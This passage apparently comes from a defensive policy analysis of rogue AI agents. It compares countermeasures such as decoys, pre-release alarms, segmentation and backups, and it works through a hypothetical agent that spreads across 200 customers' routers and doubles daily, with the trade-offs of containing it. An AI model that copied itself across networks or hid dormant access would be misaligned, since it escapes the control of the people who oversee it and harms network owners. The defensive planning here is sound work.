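| Decoys and searches for dormant access | Little | Some | High | Some | Specialists' time |
| Alarms before model releases | Some | Little | High | Some | Early access to models |
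| Identity checks and policing | Little | Some | Little | High | Police time and customers' privacy |

Segmentation, offline backups, expiring credentials and patching help under all four views. Defenders can use them without first deciding whether the intruder is a criminal, a state or a rogue agent. A small hospital that can afford only a few projects should start with these.

The other measures can conflict over authority as well as money. Suppose a provider finds an agent on 200 customers' routers. Someone who fears sudden compromise would disconnect them all immediately, while someone who fears a hidden build-up would want to watch a few for a week to learn where else the agent has copies. The police might also ask for that week to identify an operator. If the number of infected routers doubles daily, it could exceed 25,000 by the end of the week.

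A reasonable compromise is to copy the agent from a few routers, disconnect all 200 and study the copies on an isolated network. Investigators would lose some evidence, because the captured copies could no longer communicate with the others. To do this quickly, the provider and the police would have to agree beforehand who decides and how long they are willing to wait.
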